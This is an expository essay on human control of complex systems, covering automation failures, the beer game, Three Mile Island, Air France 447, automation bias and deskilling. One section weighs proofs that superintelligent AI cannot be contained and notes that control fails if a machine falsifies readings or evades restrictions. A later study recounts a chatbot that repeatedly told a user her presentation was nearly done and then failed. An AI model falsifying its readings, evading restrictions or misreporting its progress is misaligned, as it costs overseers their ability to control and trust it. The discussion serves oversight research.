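Control gets much harder when actions take time to work or affect things the controller is not watching. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner tested this by having volunteers run simulated communities. In one study, 12 people had almost unlimited power over Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa, and were asked to improve the lives of its inhabitants. Most began well, but better food and medicine let the population grow until the land could no longer feed it, and most of the simulations ended in famine. In another study, 48 people each served for ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town modeled with about 2,000 variables. Some mayors left the town prosperous and others ruined it, and their intelligence test scores were poor predictors of how well they did.

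The successful mayors tended to ask why things happened and to check the effects of their decisions. The unsuccessful ones moved from problem to problem and, although feedback was available, often assumed that a measure had worked because they had ordered it. Dörner called such decisions ballistic, because a gunner cannot steer a cannonball after firing it.

People in these studies were governing for the first time, in worlds with invented rules, so the results may exaggerate how badly experienced people do. Dörner (1990) reports that 45 executives did better than students in a simulation of a nomadic people in the Sahel. Dörner and Güss later classified the errors people make in the same kind of simulation and in simulations of a chocolate company and a wildfire, so similar mistakes turn up in quite different settings.

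The beer game isolates the effect of delay. Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week every player orders from the next one up the chain, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, but only the retailer sees this.

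Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that players turned this single small step into large swings, first running out of beer and then holding far too much. In his 1989 results for 11 teams, costs averaged $2,028 per team, about ten times the $204 that a simple, well-chosen ordering rule would have cost. Demand in the shop rose by four cases a week, but orders at the factory rose by about 28. Most players blamed the customers, and when asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, they drew it rising and falling.

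Sterman traced much of the trouble to players who kept ordering to make up a shortage without counting what they had already ordered. He illustrates the mistake with a diner who orders a meal whenever a waiter passes, because he is still hungry. The following invented example shows how much difference this makes. A shop wants 20 cases in stock, sales rise from four to eight cases a week in week 1, and deliveries take three weeks. Two managers each order enough to replace the week's sales and make up any shortage, but only one counts the cases already on the way.

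| Week | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock if the manager ignores cases on the way | 16 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 48 |
| Stock if the manager counts them | 16 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The two stockrooms look the same up to week 3. The careful manager orders 20 cases in week 1, enough to fill the shelf and the supply line, and eight every week after that. The other manager orders 12, 16, 20, 16 and 8 cases in successive weeks, then nothing for four weeks, and the swings get larger.

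In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone in the chain how customer demand varied, and the swings persisted. The players still did not understand the effects of their own orders. Understanding them takes little knowledge, since the careful manager in the table only needs to add up a column of outstanding orders. People can understand the customers, the prices and the product and still lose control because they are missing one fact about timing.

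### Three Mile Island

Trained operators who know their plant well can still lose control if they are wrong about its current state. At Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

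A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps then started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators had no instrument that measured the water around the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. This works in normal running, when a fuller system means a fuller tank. But the open valve left a hole at the top of the tank, and water and steam surged up towards it, so the level in the tank rose while the core was losing water.

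Training had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the system would then have no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. When they saw the level rising, they cut back the emergency pumps a few minutes into the accident. This would have been the right response if there had been no leak, as they believed. Some evidence pointed to the leak, such as high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so they expected that pipe to be hot. More than a hundred alarms were also going off. The leak lasted two hours and 22 minutes, until a supervisor who had just come on shift had a second valve closed. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

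The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The operators had feedback throughout and acted on their readings within minutes, but their control failed because the quantity they watched no longer tracked the one that mattered. In this case, a partly correct model of the system was more dangerous than no model, because doing nothing would have been better than intervening.

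Other people already had the knowledge that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had also cut the emergency water, but they found the leak after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send the plants new instructions, but it had not done so by the time the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

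### Proofs that nobody can predict every program

At Three Mile Island, better instruments and training could have supplied the missing understanding. Some computer scientists argue that no instrument or training could do so for sufficiently advanced AI, even in principle. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

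Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They asked whether a checking program could examine any other program and tell whether running it would harm people. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists and is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input, and write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
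3. The new program does harm exactly when T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops, for any T, which Turing proved impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

They think this applies to a superintelligent machine because such a machine could presumably run any program, so containing it would require a checker that works on every program.

The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only a checker that is never wrong or unsure about any program. A checker that may answer "not proven safe" can exist, and its users can refuse to run whatever it does not clear, though they will reject some harmless programs. Undecidability also depends on programs being able to run without limit. Running a program for 10,000 steps is enough to find out whether it stops within that limit.

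A language model uses a fixed amount of computation to produce each word, so that computation always stops. The difficulty in practice is the number of possible inputs. A model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 of them, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction. An AI agent that keeps running, writes programs and starts them comes closer to the unlimited case that the proof describes.

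Yampolskiy makes the broadest case that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He notes that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable even in principle, and he thinks researchers should settle that before spending years on solutions. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks a method that could control it would also work in easier cases. In his view, restricting such a machine with sealed environments, off switches and tripwires is only a temporary measure. He also thinks partial safety is worthless when the danger is extinction, and that people will get only one chance at the hardest case.

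Although solving the hardest case would also solve the easier ones, failing at it proves nothing about them. Yampolskiy concedes that simple programs can be controlled, and says that one for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable". Its board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, so it is possible to check them all. All the systems that anyone has built lie between that program and a self-improving superintelligence. Yampolskiy also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

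Choosing an extreme worst case can also amount to assuming that nobody can stop the machine. In the blog essay that tells Jessica's story, aelkus compares some AI theorists with horror writers, who give their monster hidden motives, foresight of every move and endless ability to adapt. The comparison is fair to the most abstract arguments, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. aelkus also credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with a more modest point that does not require these assumptions. If a game has known legal moves and a clear way to score them, a program that adjusts its play to score higher can come to beat its designer. The designer then understands the rules and the learning method but cannot foresee the next move.

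A designer who cannot foresee a game-playing program's next move can still control it by capping its playing time, turning it off or choosing a different game. Similarly, a security guard can deny a program any outside connection without working out what it would have done with one. Here feedback and restriction replace prediction, as they did for Ashby's regulators. These methods fail if the first error is a disaster, or if the machine can falsify the readings or get around the restriction. Yampolskiy's argument is strong for machines that meet either condition, but he has not shown that every advanced AI must meet one.

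### How much understanding is enough

How much a controller has to know depends mainly on how soon errors appear and whether anyone can undo them. When errors appear at once and do little harm, as with office heating, the controller only needs to know which way to adjust the system. The hospital's auditors could judge the diagnostic system by its results without knowing how it reached them. When effects are delayed, the controller must also keep track of which earlier actions have yet to take full effect, which players in the beer game forgot to do. If the first error would cause irreparable harm, someone must either know beforehand what the system will do or build it so that it cannot cause that harm.

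Operators can work with a fairly shallow model of a system, but they must know which reading tracks the goal, what each available action does to that reading, and how long the effect takes. They can learn all of this by keeping the system near its target, even if they cannot explain it. That experience cannot teach them to recognize when their model no longer holds, because they seldom see the system in any other state. They can learn that only by rehearsing failures or from someone who knows why the reading normally tracks the goal.

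Designers should have that deeper knowledge and pass on what operators need. The operators at Three Mile Island could have kept control without being able to derive the behaviour of steam and water if they had been given one instruction, that a rising water level in the pressuriser with falling pressure may mean a leak.

Large AI models are unusual because even their designers lack much of this knowledge. Developers know how they trained a model but cannot trace in detail why it gives a particular answer, so they cannot give users a complete list of warning signs. Tests, independent records and limited access still give developers control over uses where errors are visible and reversible, but much less over a model that could do permanent damage in a situation nobody had tested.

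## What happens to human judgement when people supervise machines?

Better automation fails less often, so its operators get less chance to learn what failure looks like. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined this problem among people who run factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator with work that only a skilled, practised and well-informed person could do. Bainbridge called this an irony because the outcome is the direct opposite of the expected one.

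### How automation makes the operator's job harder

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to watch the machine handle routine cases and take over in abnormal ones that it cannot manage.

Automating routine cases also takes away the operator's practice. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may take over as a novice, when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. If the readings then swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the process is faulty or his own corrections are clumsy. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Some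 of Bainbridge's contemporaries worried that automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't get that preparation.

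Even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice if the alarms stop working.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", though it is impossible mainly while the process is running. The hospital's auditors could check a diagnostic system that was better than they were because they later learned the right answers from biopsies and returning patients.

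### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected.

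The co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The speed display on the left was correct again after 29 seconds. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a warning began to sound continuously because the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

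The stall warning gave misleading feedback. The aircraft was flying so abnormally that its speed readings became invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The autopilot handed control to the pilots when the data it used became unreliable. The other co-pilot, who was monitoring, had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but made only 11 take-offs and nine landings. Assuming he flew by hand for ten minutes each time, that comes to 3 hours 20 minutes, or less than 2% of his flying. The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently. The pilots had less than a minute to work out what had happened.

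The accident illustrates her argument but does not prove it. Other A330 crews had lost their speed readings in much the same way and kept control. The BEA's list of causes includes the crew's failure to connect the lost readings with the procedure for them, which better training might have prevented without any change to the autopilot. Airline accidents also became rarer over the decades as cockpits became more automated, so automation may well prevent more crashes than pilots cause by taking over badly.

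### Lapses of vigilance and automation bias

People who supervise machines are prone to two kinds of failure. They may stop noticing problems (a lapse of vigilance) or accept a machine's output without checking it adequately (automation bias).

People are more likely to miss something rare, even when they are looking for it. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

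People also become less alert when they supervise a machine whose reliability is constant, though most buyers would prefer such a machine. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout caught 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught 82%.

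Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999 with another simulated flying task. Some volunteers had a computer aid that was right most of the time, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, the volunteers using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The aided group also followed wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. In a follow-up, pairs of people made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made volunteers less likely to follow bad advice, but they still missed events the aid did not flag.

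These volunteers were students in a laboratory, and professionals with more at stake may do better. Some people make the opposite mistake and trust the machine too little. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes doctors who see a system make an error and then become reluctant to act on its output even when it is right. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Supervisors therefore need to know when to trust the machine, since telling them to trust it less would only replace one error with the other.

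### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

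The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI beat people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same interface for several tasks, and two of them show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
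| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision, as in most human oversight.

Giving a supervisor the final say can lower accuracy. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer corrects six of its ten errors but overrules eight of its right answers. Together they get 88 right. Now suppose the supplier improves the system to 98 out of 100 and the reviewer's skill stays the same. She corrects about one of the two errors and overrules about nine right answers, which leaves roughly 90. Her reviews now lower the total by about eight cases instead of two, although she is no worse at reviewing.

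These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that the losses might be disappearing. The newest evidence does not support this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Hardly any of these papers had been part of the earlier analysis.

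The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. The human checks on the AI agents' work were also small. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Averages like these also provide little information about rare disasters, which are the main reason for keeping a supervisor.

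### Loss of skill

If supervisors lose skill by using a machine, they also become worse at checking it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 examinations, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

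Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, and found no significant decline once the AI was gone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with members of the American public. Some participants could ask GPT-5, an AI model, for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

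| Result when working without AI | No earlier AI use | After using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas found, 19 experienced doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Polyps found, 6 experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Polyps found, 7 inexperienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Fraction problems solved, first trial (Liu and colleagues) | 74% | 57% |
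| Fraction problems solved, second trial (Liu and colleagues) | 77% | 71% |
| Reading questions solved, third trial (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 76% |

The 17-point gap in the first fraction trial is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The trial therefore kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the others, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second trial, they decided whom to drop using a test taken before any AI help, and the gap shrank to six points.

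Part of the gap reflects practice that the AI users missed, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. The people without an assistant had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many of the AI users had read off the answers. Motivation also played a part, since AI users skipped more problems in the first and third trials. In the second trial, people who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

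After the AI arrived, the centres in the Polish study switched it on or off according to the date, and the doctors did almost half of their examinations without it. They were still getting plenty of practice, so lost skill is a less likely explanation for the result than a change in how they looked at the screen or a change in the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

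The Norwegian trial is larger and followed each doctor through all three periods. For its experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a fall as large as the 31% in Poland looks unlikely there. But the AI had not helped these doctors, and they may have relied on it less. It is not yet known whether years of working with AI make doctors worse, and Bainbridge's worry about people who never learn the work by hand is even harder to test. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own, which is the opposite of what she feared.

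### When oversight rules protect bad systems

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. In 2022 the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people cannot do the overseeing these policies expect of them, for the reasons shown by experiments on automation bias, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can answer critics of an unreliable system by saying that an official has the final word, instead of showing that the system is good enough to use.

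Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. His argument is strongest where nobody has tested the supervisors. It is weaker as a case against all oversight, because even a poor supervisor may stop the worst errors, and removing her would not improve the algorithm.

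A marketing campaign in South Korea shows that a required signature can be a weak safeguard. On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, Starbucks Korea promoted a steel cup called the Tank under the name "Tank Day". The military government had put down the uprising with troops and tanks, killing hundreds. The slogan, "Tak on the desk!", recalled the police's false claim in 1987 that a student who died under torture had collapsed when an investigator struck a desk. Inside Retail (2026) reports that weekly payments at the chain fell by 26.3%, and the company dismissed its chief executive.

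Seven people approved Starbucks Korea's "Tank Day" campaign in four stages, according to The Korea Times' *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?* (2026). The company's inquiry found that some of them signed routinely without opening the design file, and that the campaign skipped the usual legal review to save time (Malay Mail, 2026). Staff said they had asked an AI for suggestions, though it is unclear whether they used any.

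The approvers probably never had a chance to stop the slogan, because the team inserted it on 8 May without telling its superiors, according to Inside Retail. The approvers did have the name and date in front of them, which the team had settled by 15 April, and none of them objected. Having seven approvers may have made each of them less careful, since each could assume that somebody else had read the file. Afterwards the company planned to close all its stores early one Monday so that staff could watch a recorded session with professors, according to Fortune (2026). The session may help people recognise an offensive date, provided they open the file.

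### When checking works

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues accepted in 2019 that people become complacent when they supervise reliable machines. They argued that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at that particular kind of decision. The human check is weakest when the machine is usually right, so the machine has to be good enough to do without it. They preferred to divide a decision into parts and give each part to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, so that the person has more to do than watch.

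The meta-analyses give this proposal some support, since divided work was associated with better results. However, a system can be much better than people on average and much worse for a particular group of patients or in unusual weather, and someone has to discover this. Zerilli and colleagues allow for such differences by judging each kind of decision separately, but an agency can do that only for the kinds it has thought to test.

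People who have to check a machine need time, information, real alternatives and practice. They need time to think and to catch up with the situation, which the crew of Flight 447 could not do in 46 seconds. Bainbridge thought that a machine must respond if a failure develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If there are several minutes to respond, a person can take over.

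People supervising a machine need information besides its own verdict, and they need to be able to see when it is having difficulty. Bainbridge noticed that an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault until it is too late to recover. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to signal when they were compensating more than usual. Explanations from the machine are less certain to help. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but were associated with larger improvements over people alone in the 2026 one.

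A supervisor who has no real alternative to the machine's decision can only accept it. Stopping a chemical process may be cheap, but a crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, and an employee who delays a launch when managers want speed may suffer personally for it. Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by giving them a simulator. Because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, she held that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may therefore require the most spending on training.

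Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring, and it gets harder as automation increases, which is one reason Baum and colleagues put so much of the oversight before and after the agent's run. This approach suits an office assistant that makes small mistakes, but it would not have helped the crew of Flight 447 after the autopilot disconnected.

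### Is the supervisor in control or merely present?

A person can hold a job title, sign a document or sit in a cockpit without being in control. Chin and colleagues set four conditions for control that can be used to test whether a supervisor has it. She must be able to change the goal, get information and act on it in time, have enough different responses available, and work in an organisation whose other goals do not undermine hers. Starbucks Korea's approvers had the authority to refuse, but some of them never looked at the information, and the company's emphasis on speed worked against them.

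An organisation can find out whether a supervisor meets these conditions by planting faults and counting how many she catches. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners see. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often for practice, because operators would stop trusting it. Operators should therefore be able to tell afterwards which faults were tests. Exercises in which the machine hands over control without warning show how quickly the supervisor can take over and whether she can still do the job.

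A supervisor's work is better measured by comparing the machine's results with and without her corrections than by counting how often she overrules it. The reviewer in the invented example overruled a good system about ten times in every hundred cases and made the results much worse. Serious errors should be counted separately, because a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy but reliably stops the one error that would kill someone may be well worth having.

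A supervisor can control a machine without outperforming it on individual cases. The hospital's medical board controlled the diagnostic system by setting its priorities, without making the diagnoses itself. A test of control therefore has to match the supervisor's role. For the board, that means asking for a change in priorities and seeing whether the diagnoses change.

A supervisor who catches 18 of 20 planted faults will probably catch a smaller share of real ones, because people are much better at finding what they see often. If testers plant a fault in one case out of 50 and real faults occur in one out of 10,000, faults are 200 times as common in the test as in normal work.

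## Do people judge correctly who is in control?

An attribution of control is a judgement that a particular person, group or machine is or was in control. People can attribute control where there is none, or fail to recognise it where it exists. A supervisor who catches faults planted as a test has some evidence that she controls her machine, but most people never take such a test. They judge their own control by how much they feel they have, and onlookers judge it by whom they are inclined to blame.

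### The illusion of control

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion of control as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. She predicted that features of games of skill, such as choice and competition, would make people overconfident in games of chance. In her best-known experiment, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, report that 27 people chose their ticket and 26 took one the experimenter handed them. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

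In another experiment, Langer revealed a ticket's three numbers over several days to some people and all at once to others. She then offered both groups a swap for a ticket in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers over several days, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

A high asking price for a lottery ticket does not prove that the owner expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may like the player on their ticket, or dread selling a ticket that then wins. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, participants chose or received lottery numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or chocolates, and those who chose were no more confident of a good result than those who didn't. In some later experiments, the researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes. A minority of the people who chose a box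 did think it more likely than the others to hold the prize, but they had thought so before they chose it.

Suppose three people in ten believe that the middle box of three is lucky. If people choose their own box, all three believers take the middle one and report a good chance of winning. If the experimenter hands out boxes at random, only one person in ten both believes the middle box is lucky and receives it. The group that chose therefore looks more confident, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs.

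Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the box experiment with 3,064 Americans, who all read that the three boxes had equal chances. Still, 20.7% of those who answered before getting a box gave unequal odds, as did 22.2% of those who got one at random and 22.0% of those who chose one. Superstition and gambling problems predicted these false beliefs, but choosing a box did not.

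Earlier attempts had also failed. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, quotes a 1995 article that reported four failed attempts to reproduce Langer's result and a related one. In contrast, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis of several ways of inducing the illusion, found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. This is fairly large but probably an overestimate, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Clark and Wohl still defend part of Langer's idea, arguing that lottery players who pick family birthdays evidently believe the game involves more than chance. Many people do hold such beliefs, but being allowed to choose does little to create them.

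People can also underestimate their control. In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) had people click a mouse that sometimes changed the colour of a screen. According to Collins's *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. People with no control can only overestimate it, so experiments that use only games of chance would find overconfidence even if people were just guessing badly. Other researchers have questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers, and she handled all the data files for this one. But Moore reports on Many Co-Authors, a site where her co-authors account for their joint work, that a direct repeat of one of the three experiments largely succeeded.

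### The feeling of being in control

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. They distinguish the feeling of control that accompanies an action from the judgement of control that people make afterwards. They measure the judgement by asking people about it, and often measure the feeling through intentional binding, an effect in which a deliberate action and its result seem closer together in time than they are.

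Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported the effect in 2002. Volunteers pressed a key, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and used a fast clock to say when each had happened. They placed the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 46 milliseconds too early, so the interval between their estimates was only 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the interval between their estimates was 308 milliseconds.

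Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied the method to flying. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another one appeared in the way. Someone or something then had to choose a new heading, set it with a wheel and press a button to carry it out. The experiment had four levels of automation:

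| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the wheel | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds after the button press to report whether the conflict was over, and the participants estimated the delay. At level 4, they timed it from a light and a sound that marked the computer's command. Their estimates grew longer with each level of automation, except at the shortest delay, where the differences were not significant. They also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3, and these ratings fell with each level.

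As people did less in this study, they felt less in control, which seems accurate. But at level 3 nothing happened until the person pressed the button, so in a real cockpit they could veto the action by not pressing it. Participants still felt less like the cause than at level 2, where they had only copied the computer's heading onto the wheel. Feeling in control appears to depend on how much people do, which is a poor guide to how much they can decide or stop.

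Researchers dispute whether intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived time between an action and its outcome, measures people's sense of control. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, conclude that it mainly reflects how predictable the outcome is. They cite an experiment that produced the same shortening in people who only watched a virtual copy of their arm press a button. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, found that under some conditions binding weakens as people learn a task, even though their control should be improving.

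People's feeling of control can also differ from their judgement of who is in control. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had 50 people play a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In one version, the player pressed an arrow key, the computer said "left" or "right" to match, and the ghost moved. In the other, the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. In both versions, the time between the key press and the voice felt shorter than it was, which is taken as a sign of feeling in control, but the time between the voice and the ghost's movement did not. When asked, players mostly said they had caused the movement only when they had picked the direction. They judged the two versions correctly, even though their feeling of control did not differ between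 them. The second interval may be an unfair test, since the player did nothing during it.

How much control people feel when they use an AI assistant depends on both its design and the user. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) tested a program that asks the user questions and drafts an email from the answers. People felt less in control with it than when they wrote the email themselves or instructed an AI in their own words. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (Fu, Antone and colleagues, 2025), 462 people wrote with AI. Employed participants came to see events as more under their own control, while unemployed ones tended to feel less in control.

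*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. Most said that AI had made them more able to shape their lives, and its mistakes did little to change their minds. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it. Some participants credited AI with higher pay or a new career, but the study had no comparison group and recruited only people who already used chatbots daily. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling greater agency may not bring any lasting gain. Many of the same people felt powerless over what AI would do to society.

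### Whom people blame when control is shared

Onlookers usually judge who was in control by assigning blame. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame, and in most of the studies its causal role, from 0 to 100.

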